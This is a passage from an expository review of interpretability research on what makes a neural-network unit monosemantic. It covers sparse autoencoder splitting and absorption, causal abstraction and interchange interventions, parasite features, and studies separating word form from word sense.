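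An SAE's training objective can favor splitting a feature that has no parts, so a split does not by itself show that the broad latent was a compound. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that supports this. The data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. Yet over a wide range of sparsity penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a better training score, counting both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, than the best dictionary of two latents.

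In *absorption*, a broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it would be expected to cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for female names and another for "Lily". Training may push the broad latent to fire for every female name except Lily.

Shi and colleagues explain the incentive with a small model from Chanin and colleagues. Let **w**₁ be the direction for "female name" and **w**₂ a perpendicular direction for what is special about "Lily". The activations are **w**₁ for most female names and **w**₁ + **w**₂ for Lily. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

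1. It has one latent for **w**₁ and one for **w**₂. Both fire for Lily, with a total activation of 2.
2. It has one latent for **w**₁ that stays silent for Lily, and one for **w**₁ + **w**₂ that fires only for Lily. The total activation is 1.

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. If 10 percent of inputs contain another female name and 5 percent contain Lily, the average total activation falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Many SAEs require directions of length 1, which raises the activation for Lily to 1.41, but the average is still lower, at about 0.17.

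Both dictionaries satisfy the coherence condition, so it does not distinguish them. In the first dictionary, two latents can be active at once, so the limit is 1/3, and their overlap is 0. In the second, only one latent is active at a time, so the limit is 1, and the overlap is 0.71.

Chanin and colleagues also found a latent in Gemma 2 that fired for words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not for "short". A different latent fired for that word. Turning it off reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 points on the model's internal scale, while turning off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared once they removed the part of the latent's direction that stood for the letter S, so the "short" latent represented both the word and its first letter. This is good evidence, but only for one latent in one SAE. The Arabic-script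 latent that misses the prefix "al-" may be a similar case, since another latent for Arabic script fires on that prefix.

### Canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger SAEs approach a final list of features. They call units *canonical* if they form a unique, complete list and cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2.

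*Stitching* tests whether an SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent repeats something already there. The smaller GPT-2 SAEs were incomplete by this test. Latents from the larger SAE tended to improve the reconstruction when their directions had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller one. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these compared with the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

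Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAEs were combining features. In simple splitting, each narrow latent would instead come from a single broad latent.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example they credit to Lewis Smith. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, using six features. A small SAE may learn those six, while a larger one may learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

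| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| Largest overlap | 0 | 0.5 |
| Limit on overlap | 1/3 | 1 |

Both dictionaries satisfy the coherence condition, but the sparsity penalty favors the nine. Making the SAE larger makes such combinations more likely. In the extreme, it could have a separate latent for every training input.

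Leask and colleagues looked for parts inside latents by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that reconstructs the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a network's activations. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

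These parts make sense to people. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

"Einstein" may still be more than a compound. Any direction can be written as a sum of other directions, so a breakdown is informative only if it uses few parts, reuses them elsewhere and leaves little out. The meta-SAE used few parts and reused them, but it explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. The other 45 percent may be noise, or it may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even so, the results are strong evidence against assuming that a latent is indivisible because it came from a large SAE. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist,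 and advise researchers to choose the SAE size that suits their task.

### Days of the week on a circle

The definition also assumes that a feature is one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Leask and colleagues mention one such finding in GPT-2, where a cluster of SAE latents traces a cycle when it reconstructs weekday names.

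Seven evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each day of the week, need only two dimensions, but a researcher could describe them with seven directions. The largest overlap is 0.90, which satisfies the coherence condition because only one day is usually present at a time. Each latent would have an obvious label and pass a test based on human concepts. But a list of seven latents omits the order of the days, which the circle captures. Moving forward three days is the same rotation from any starting day, so a network could use the circle to do arithmetic with days.

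Two perpendicular directions would describe the circle more compactly, but neither would have a sensible meaning on its own, because identifying the day takes both. If Monday is at the far right, the value along the horizontal direction is highest for Monday, somewhat lower for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for Thursday.

One reply is to let a unit have more than one dimension, as long as it doesn't divide into independent parts. A space that contains both colour and shape divides into two units, because colour and shape can vary independently. A circle is a single unit, because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other. By this standard, the weekday circle is one unit whose meaning is "day of the week", and the days are its values. This seems the best way to save the definition, but the unit is no longer a direction, and most scores for separateness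 don't apply to it.

Curves are harder still. Shi and colleagues note that the weekday circles at least lie in a flat plane, but they also describe a model that represents character counts along a more complicated curve. An SAE can cover such a curve with many latents, each covering a short stretch. The number of latents depends on how accurately the SAE has to follow the curve, so it is weak evidence of how many meanings there are.

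### Choosing the grain by description length

We need a criterion for choosing between six latents and nine, or between one circle and seven days. One candidate is *minimum description length*, a principle from statistics that favors whichever description takes the fewest bits in total. For an SAE, the total is the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary plus the number needed to record the activations on every input using that dictionary.

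The principle handles the extreme case of one latent per input well. Each input would take few bits to record, but the dictionary would be as long as the data. It also handles the days of the week well. In a layer with 512 neurons, a direction takes 4,096 bits if each coefficient takes 8. Seven separate directions therefore take 28,672 bits, while a circle needs only two directions, which take 8,192 bits, plus a short rule for where the days sit on it. Recording which day is present takes the same number of bits either way, so the circle is the shorter description.

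Coloured shapes show how much description length depends on the code. Suppose every combination is equally common, and ignore the bits needed to record activation strengths. With nine latents, it takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, to say which one is active. With six, a simple code specifies one of the 15 possible pairs, which takes 3.91 bits. Nine latents therefore save 0.74 bits per input, but their three extra directions take 12,288 bits to describe. They give the shorter description after about 17,000 inputs, far fewer than the billions SAEs train on.

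A better code would use the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Picking one of three colours and one of three shapes also takes 3.17 bits, so the nine latents no longer have an advantage, and the six give a shorter total description because their dictionary is shorter. The principle gives the intended answer here only if whoever designs the code already knows that colour and shape are separate properties.

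An ideal code needs as many bits for the female-name dictionary with absorption as for the one without it, because both have two directions and distinguish the same three kinds of input: no female name, Lily, and any other female name.

The number of latents needed also depends on the data and the required accuracy. If a network's activations for greyhounds and spaniels differ only slightly, a description with a loose error tolerance can use one latent for dogs, but a stricter tolerance will require more. Bricken and colleagues looked for an information-based measure of dictionary quality but had not found a satisfactory one by 2023.

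Description length is still better than deciding by eye how finely to divide features, because a researcher has to state the code, the data and the tolerance, so others can check the calculation. Its main weakness is that it measures how briefly someone can describe the activations and ignores how later layers use them. Later layers might respond to blue and to square separately, or only to blue squares, and the shortest description of the activations would be the same in both cases.

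## One meaning as one causal role

The causal definition starts from questions about cause and effect, such as whether later layers respond to blue and square separately or only to blue squares. Under this definition, a unit has one meaning if it carries one variable that the network uses in its computation. A *variable* is anything that can take different values, such as the colour of a shape or whether two shapes match. The network uses a variable if changing its value would change what the network goes on to do.

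A unit that fired for every cat and nothing else would match a human concept perfectly, but it would fail the causal definition if it had no effect on later layers.

### Interventions

Researchers intervene on a unit to find out what it does. They run the network, change the unit's activation partway through and let the later layers continue from the new value. The simplest intervention, *ablation*, removes the unit's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. If the output changes, the unit affects it, but ablation doesn't show which variable the unit carries.

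An *interchange intervention* is more informative. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and replaces the unit's activation in the base run with its activation from the source run. If the unit carries a certain variable, the network should behave as if only that variable had changed.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. A researcher suspects that one part of it holds the sum of the first two. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input of 1, 3, 5 and a source input of 4, 5, 6, then copies that part's activation from the source run into the base run. If the suspicion is right, the network should add 9 to 5 and output 14. If such predictions hold for all inputs, the part plays the same causal role as the sum does in the procedure the researcher had in mind.

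### A network that compares shapes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a harder task that psychologists have used to study abstract thinking. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether the shapes match.
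2. Check whether the faces match.
3. Answer "yes" if the first two steps gave the same result.

They also describe a small hand-built network for the task. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shapes (0 for a diamond, 1 for a circle) and x₃ and x₄ the faces (0 for a frown, 1 for a smile). The first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Neuron h₁ fires for a circle followed by a diamond, and h₂ for a diamond followed by a circle. Neither fires if the shapes match. If *a* stands for h₁ + h₂ and *b* for h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute

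y = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

and the answer is "yes" if y is 0. (With a plus sign in place of the second minus, the network would wrongly answer "no" when neither pair matches.)

| Shapes | Faces | *a* | *b* | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

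We can test whether h₁ and h₂ together carry the variable "the shapes match" by using two diamonds and two smiles as the base, for which the network answers "yes". The source has a diamond followed by a circle, so h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. Copying both values into the base run makes *a* equal to 1 and changes the answer to "no". Overriding the result of the algorithm's first step also changes its answer to "no", so the network and the algorithm agree.

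If they agree on all such interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In symbols:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps *i* to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

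*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't determine which part of the network carries which variable. Researchers also need an *alignment*, which sorts the network's parts into separate blocks, one for each variable and one for everything left over, and gives a rule for reading each variable from its block. In the shape network, h₁ and h₂ form one block, and the rule is that the shapes match if the two activations are equal.

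A single neuron from the block does not carry the variable. If the base is a circle followed by a diamond and the source is a diamond followed by a circle, copying only h₁ leaves both neurons at 0. The network then treats the shapes as matching, although they match in neither input.

Neurons in trained networks rarely line up this neatly with an algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained for the same kind of task, in which no group of neurons matched the variables. Rotating the axes of the activation space was enough to find directions that did. The method, *distributed alignment search*, adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. Its score is the share of interventions on new examples that have the predicted effects.

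### Evidence for monosemanticity and what it consists of

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that causal role is part of what monosemanticity is, and that several of the other tests are not. Its argument has four steps:

1. Researchers use five criteria, namely the four main definitions and a short description in ordinary language, and these are not equivalent.
2. These criteria do different jobs. Some provide evidence that a unit is monosemantic, but not proof. Others pick out properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. The rest say what being monosemantic consists of.
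3. Only two criteria do the last job, namely that the unit carries one causally relevant variable and that splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen grain.
4. Once researchers separate the three jobs, much of their apparent disagreement disappears.

A fever is evidence of flu, but having flu consists of being infected with a virus, and some infected people have no fever. In the same way, similar inputs and a matching concept seem best treated as evidence that a unit has one meaning, and a short description as an aid to understanding it. If so, a unit could lack all three and still be monosemantic.

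The shape network illustrates the requirement about splitting. A researcher could divide the block of h₁ and h₂ into two units, one for each order of circle and diamond. But the later layers use only the sum of the two neurons, so the division doesn't help explain the network's answers. The division would help if another part of the network responded to h₁ alone. The same reasoning can be applied to coloured shapes to settle whether six latents or nine, either of which an SAE may learn, explain the network better. If later layers use colour and shape separately, splitting "blue square" into "blue" and "square" improves the explanation.

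The third step is the weakest, because someone who uses "monosemantic" to mean "matches one human concept" could reverse the argument and treat a single causal role as only evidence of such a match. The best way to defend the step is to find units for which the causal criteria give a more sensible answer than the other criteria do.

### Roles that the inputs don't reveal

Smith's loop counter, the variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step, is one such case. A neural network unit that held this count would go through the same values whether the input was about cats or contract law. An intervention could still reveal what the unit does, since replacing a count of 2 with a count of 1 should make the network repeat the step one extra time.

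The counter's inputs are very varied, but it seems wrong to conclude that it has many meanings, or none. The example is hypothetical. Smith sees no reason why language models should not contain variables like this, but has not found one.

Zhang and Wang give an example from an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the", and another fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. A researcher who looked only at the inputs would give them separate labels.

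Their directions, however, have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction, at equal strength, to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active, and measured the change in the model's raw score for "aim" as the next word. One direction raised the score by 0.56 on average and the other by 0.61, and the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943. Pairs of latents with dissimilar directions, matched for how often they fire, had a much smaller effect. Both "the" and "whose" tend to come before nouns, so both latents may help the model predict a noun.

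This is a case of feature sharding. An SAE might likewise have several latents that each fire for colour in a particular kind of sentence, rather than one general colour latent. Only one of them needs to be active at a time, so the SAE can stay sparse and still reconstruct the activations well. About 21.5 percent of latent pairs with similar directions fired in largely separate places. That doesn't show that all these pairs have the same effects, because the intervention on "the" and "whose" tested only one pair and one target word.

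The example is good evidence that labels based on inputs can miss what latents have in common, but weaker evidence that the two latents have the same meaning. A unit's causal role includes both what activates it and its effects, and these latents share only their effects. If the network's variable is "a noun is coming", each latent represents part of it.

### One unit in several circuits

A unit might do different jobs in different parts of the network. Smith noticed something like this in small language models. Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. He concludes that a unit's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere.

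*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and interventions on it influence behaviour connected with both. This may be too strict a standard for having one meaning. For instance, InceptionV1's dog-head neuron would count as polysemantic if interventions on it affected how the network handles both left-facing and right-facing heads.

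A unit can also have several effects while carrying only one variable. A language model can use the number of a noun to choose between "is" and "are" and between "it" and "they", just as a program can read the same variable in many places. If a unit carries grammatical number, copying its value from a plural sentence into a singular one should change the verb in one context and the pronoun in another. If the same copying changed the verb in some sentences and the tone of the text in others, "grammatical number" would no longer adequately describe the unit.

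However, no experiment covers every context. Even if researchers find that a unit plays one causal role in sentences with relative clauses, it may play a different one in computer code.

### When almost any algorithm fits

A more serious problem is that causal abstraction depends on how researchers translate activations into variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second circuit for the task with shapes and faces. The circuit checks whether the shapes match, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it holds the variable "the faces match". Yet a researcher can calculate that variable from "the shapes match" and the final answer, because the faces match exactly when those two values are both true or both false. With this translation, the circuit implements the original three-step algorithm. The required interventions are strange, since they replace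 the way the circuit computes a value instead of just changing the value, but they have all the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If there is no limit on the translation, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all possible texts can
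- no layer loses any information about the input
- every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task.

The result holds because a complicated enough translation can recover the input from a layer's activations, if they contain everything about it, and then calculate any variable from the input. If some activations lead to each output, the translation can also select activations that produce the algorithm's answer.

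The problem also appeared in an experiment with Pythia language models. The models read sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The experiment tested whether the models implement an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, every interchange intervention had the result the algorithm predicted, even in untrained networks with random weights. Those networks can't do the task, so they don't do it by tracking the order of the names.

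This would make the causal definition empty, since a researcher could attribute almost any variable to some part of almost any network. One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, the scores of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while flexible ones scored almost perfectly throughout. That favours the linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The restriction would also hide any variable that a network stores non-linearly.

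Another way to address this problem is to test the translation on new kinds of input. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the flexible translation failed, because its earlier success had come partly from memorising particular names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists. It does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new examples.

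In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some translation works, but they deny that every such translation is a good explanation. If a child solves the task by checking whether each pair matches, we can predict that the child will also manage pairs of arrows pointing up or down. We can't make such a prediction from a translation that holds only for the examples used to find it.

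This reply seems the most promising because it gives researchers an experiment to run instead of a rule to accept. But it adds a requirement to the causal definition, since a claim that a unit carries one variable must now specify which translations were allowed and which new inputs the result covers.

Someone also has to propose the variables. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that all methods of causal inference presuppose well-defined variables and that the number of ways to define them is almost incomprehensibly large. An experiment can show that a proposed variable is wrong without revealing the alternatives. Requiring that further splitting not improve the explanation narrows the choice, but only among the splits someone has tried.

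### Misleading interventions

Even with a simple translation, an intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the shape network, no input makes h₁ and h₂ fire together. But if the base is a circle followed by a diamond and the source is a diamond followed by a circle, copying only h₂ from the source into the base sets both neurons to 1. Under the rule for reading the block, equal activations mean matching shapes, but the later layers add the activations, get 2 and treat the shapes as different. This outcome tells us little about how the network handles real inputs.

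In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with theory and experiments that common interventions often create activations unlike those the network produces naturally. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates normally dormant pathways, because the network may then do something it would never do on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

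An intervention can mislead even when each direction involved is a normal part of the network's activity. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A different direction controls the verb. Say that negative values on it produce "is" and positive values produce "are":

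| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man", after the intervention | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The intervention in the last row uses a diagonal direction, at 45 degrees to each of the other two. The sentences differ by 2 on the gender neuron, and copying the woman's value along the diagonal changes each axis by 1. The model now writes "are". The researcher created this link between gender and the verb by choosing that direction, although the result makes it look as if the network has a variable that gives women plural verbs.

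Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They found one for gender and verbs in a real language model, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions. They found another in Llama 3.1, where the supposed variable was whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. For 27 + 64, copying in the value from a sum with no carry should change the model's answer from 91 to 81, and their interventions reliably had this kind of effect. But when they removed the two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't normally rely on those dimensions to carry, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

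A limit on translations is therefore not enough, and a successful interchange intervention is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a unit carries a variable. A better-designed control would catch some of the false positives. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions and told them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which made them much more likely to choose it. He then asked them to explain their answers and tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the information about which option the expert had named.

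In one model, a direction predicted the named option very well, and changing the activations along it had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it could not represent the option the expert had named. This direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence was unrelated to the variable he was testing. A unit can contain information about a variable, and changing the unit can alter the output, even if the network doesn't use that information.

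### From role to meaning

Even a perfect account of a unit's causal role may leave its meaning open. Nothing in the weights of the shape network refers to shapes. If x₁ and x₂ recorded whether two musical notes were high or low, h₁ and h₂ would play exactly the same role, but they would carry the variable "the notes match". To deal with this, Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, then work out the meanings of the units in between. This is sensible, but it means that a causal role determines a unit's meaning only in combination with meanings that come from somewhere else. Geiger and colleagues also require that a unit be able to misrepresent what it stands for, which is hard to explain from its causal role alone.

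The neuron in Bricken and colleagues' single-neuron model is another difficult case. It fires for both A and B and seems to carry one variable, "A or B". Splitting that variable into A and B wouldn't help explain the model's predictions, because nothing in the model distinguishes the two. The neuron therefore seems to meet both causal criteria for monosemanticity, although Bricken and colleagues use it as an example of a neuron with several meanings. Under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the neuron also has several meanings, because it fires for two distinct concepts and affects the predictions that go with both.

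A defender of the causal criteria could accept that the neuron has one meaning, on the grounds that the difference between A and B exists in the data but not in the model. This wouldn't make most cat-and-car neurons monosemantic. Later layers of InceptionV1 can tell cars from dogs using several neurons together, so splitting the mixed activity into a car direction and a dog direction improves the explanation. But then two neurons could fire for exactly the same inputs and have different numbers of meanings, if only one of their networks has other neurons that help separate those inputs.

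## Shared words and shared meanings inside language models

A unit that fires for "bank" in passages about both loans and rivers may stand for the word itself. It would then have one meaning, though it wouldn't distinguish the word's two senses. It looks polysemantic because loans and rivers have little to do with each other. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how often researchers mistake units that stand for a single word for polysemantic ones.

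### Same word or same sense

They compared four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (lender) and a synonym | "bank" (lender) and an unrelated word |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people had labelled words with their senses in WordNet, a large database of English. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs and two senses of each. They recorded the neurons' activations at the word itself in nine language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, and measured overlap mainly by cosine similarity. In every model, two sentences that shared only a word overlapped more than two that shared only a sense. The size of the effect is

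R = (S_word − S_sense) / (S_both − S_neither)

where each S is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the sense, both or neither. In the largest model, S_word was 0.117 and S_sense was 0.076. The difference is 0.041 and R was 0.45, so the full range in the denominator must be about 0.091.

If sharing a word adds *w* to the similarity and sharing a sense adds *m*, then R is (*w* − *m*) / (*w* + *m*). It is 0 when the two matter equally and 1 when only the word matters, so it differs from the word's share of the range, which is *w* / (*w* + *m*). In the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, *w* is 0.066 and *m* is 0.025, so the word accounts for about 73 percent of the range. This calculation assumes that the two effects add. The researchers found departures from this of less than 0.04 in every model and call them small, but 0.04 is nearly as large as the difference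 between *w* and *m* in the largest model, 0.041.

The choice of senses may also inflate the effect of the word. The researchers required senses to be far apart in WordNet's hierarchy to make sure they were different. But the hierarchy separates objects from activities, so a church building and a church service are far apart even though their meanings are closely related. Some of the overlap that the researchers attribute to the word "church" could therefore come from what its senses have in common. Using only homonyms, such as "bat", would avoid this.

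R falls with depth, from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last. The word inevitably has some effect, because a model starts from the same embedding for "bank" whatever the sense. R is 0.71 for GPT-2's embeddings alone. Ait Hou and Hwa take the slightly higher value in the first layer as a sign that the network amplifies the effect of the word. It seems more natural to stress the later layers, where R is far below 0.71, and to conclude that the network starts with the word and gradually distinguishes its senses.

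### Neurons that ignore the sense

The researchers then classified individual neurons. For each word, they took the difference between a neuron's average activations in the two senses and divided it by the typical spread. They called a neuron *sense-selective* if the result was above 2, and *sense-blind* if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was fairly active. Fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's neurons were selective in any layer.

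These labels rest on only 5 to 15 sentences per sense. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron whose true difference is 0.8 would fall below 0.5 by chance about a quarter of the time, so some of the "blind" neurons probably do respond to the sense. In a second check that used no sense labels, the researchers looked for neurons that fire reliably for one word and much less for others. Of these, 67 percent were sense-blind and only 0.1 percent were selective. This result is more persuasive because a neuron that stands for a word should ignore both other words and the difference between that word's senses.

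To see what the neurons do, the researchers replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons at a time with their averages. They measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Specificity is the gap between the effects on the two senses:

| Neurons removed | Change for sense A | Change for sense B | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
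| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |

On average, removing selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as removing blind ones. But removing random neurons changed the perplexity of sense-A sentences by 0.64, more than the 0.55 change from removing the neurons selective for sense A. Only the result for sense B clearly stands out from this noise. The table also doesn't show that the model uses the blind neurons to represent words. If it did, removing them should damage something that depends on the word in either sense, such as the ability to spell or repeat it, but the study didn't test this.

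Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sense-blind neurons should not count as evidence of superposition. They are right about neurons that respond to only one word, since each carries a single feature. But excluding these neurons removes only a small part of the evidence. When the researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, 6.5 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2's layer 6 lost the label, and 10.4 percent did on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 clearest word detectors per word.

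The study covers older models, the newest from 2023, and the researchers ran only the similarity comparison on the largest. Its reliance on SemCor is less of a concern because they repeated the comparison on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns in three models. In every layer, sharing a word again mattered more than sharing a sense.

### Latents that blend senses

SAEs are supposed to separate meanings that neurons mix. Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18 and 36 percent of the latents active for an ambiguous word were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model. In layer 8 of GPT-2, for example, about three of the roughly 19 latents active for a typical word were sense-blind. The percentages were similar in an SAE with four times as many latents.

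A latent counts as sense-blind if it fires about equally for both senses of a word, even if it also fires for thousands of other words. A latent for nouns would count, for example, because "bank" is a noun in both of its main senses. These figures therefore don't mean that a third of latents stand for individual words.

The study's most striking example probably belongs in that group. One latent in layer 8 fired about equally for both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Neuronpedia automatically labelled it as a latent for adjectives and adverbs that intensify sound or scale, but it fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but it fires for both "foot" and "kick", so its firing doesn't distinguish one word from the other.

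*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) suggests better explanations. The study examined latents in Gemma 2 that fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and found that some track position in a sentence or paragraph and others track part of speech. When the researchers removed these latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no such latents. Frequent firing therefore seems to come from the model rather than from a fault in the SAE's training. The latent for 232 words could have one very general meaning, such as "a word with content, not a grammatical word like 'the'".

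Other blends do come from the SAE. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE on a larger version of GPT-2, penalizing latents whose directions a second, much smaller SAE could easily rebuild. An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the new one had separate latents for the senses in "too hot" and "me too". It also split a latent for "let" into three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. The model's activations must already have differed between these uses for an SAE to separate them.

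The separation was incomplete. The old "too" latent's firing had a correlation of 0.71 with one new latent's and 0.80 with the other's. The two new latents must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.14 with each other, so they sometimes fire together. The old latent was also easier to describe. On a test where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its description scored 0.73, against 0.68 and 0.17 for its replacements. A test based on descriptions can therefore favour a latent that mixes two senses.

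### Before the sense is settled

Ait Hou and Hwa accept that sense-blind neurons probably belong to a stage before the model resolves a word's sense. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found signs of such a stage in Llama 3.1. They compared each latent's weights with the model's embeddings to see which input tokens activate it and which output tokens it promotes. Latents tied to a clear group of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Latents that promote a clear group of output tokens were rare in the early layers but made up more than half of the latents in the last layer.

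A word's sense sometimes depends on words that come after it. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA process text from left to right, so their activations at "bank" can't reflect later words. In "I sat on the bank and watched the river", the words before "bank" don't settle its sense, so a neuron that responds to it as it does to any other "bank" may still distinguish senses when earlier words make them clear. This limit applies to seven of the nine models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested. The other two, BERT and ELECTRA, use context from both directions, and their R fell more steeply with depth.

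The same difficulty affects *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026), which measures how far apart GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 place two uses of a word. The distance was greatest in the middle layers. In the late layers the two uses moved closer together again, while the models' next-word predictions grew further apart. In one of the paper's sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so any distance from another "bank" at that point reflects the different wording before it, not the sense.

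They also swapped the word's entire list of activations between the two sentences. After swaps in the late layers of Qwen2.5, about 95 percent of the model's ten most likely next words matched the sentence the activations came from. This was almost inevitable, since the model computes its prediction from that list. The figure of 66 to 69 percent for the middle layers is more informative, because much of the computation happens after them.

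Homonyms and words with related senses behaved alike in all these experiments. But the related senses tested were distant, metaphorical ones, such as a mouse that eats cheese and a computer mouse. Psychologists have found that people, too, process such senses much like homonyms. The experiments might have shown a difference for closer senses, such as the newspaper that gets wet and the newspaper that goes bankrupt.

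### Scoring SAEs on ambiguous words

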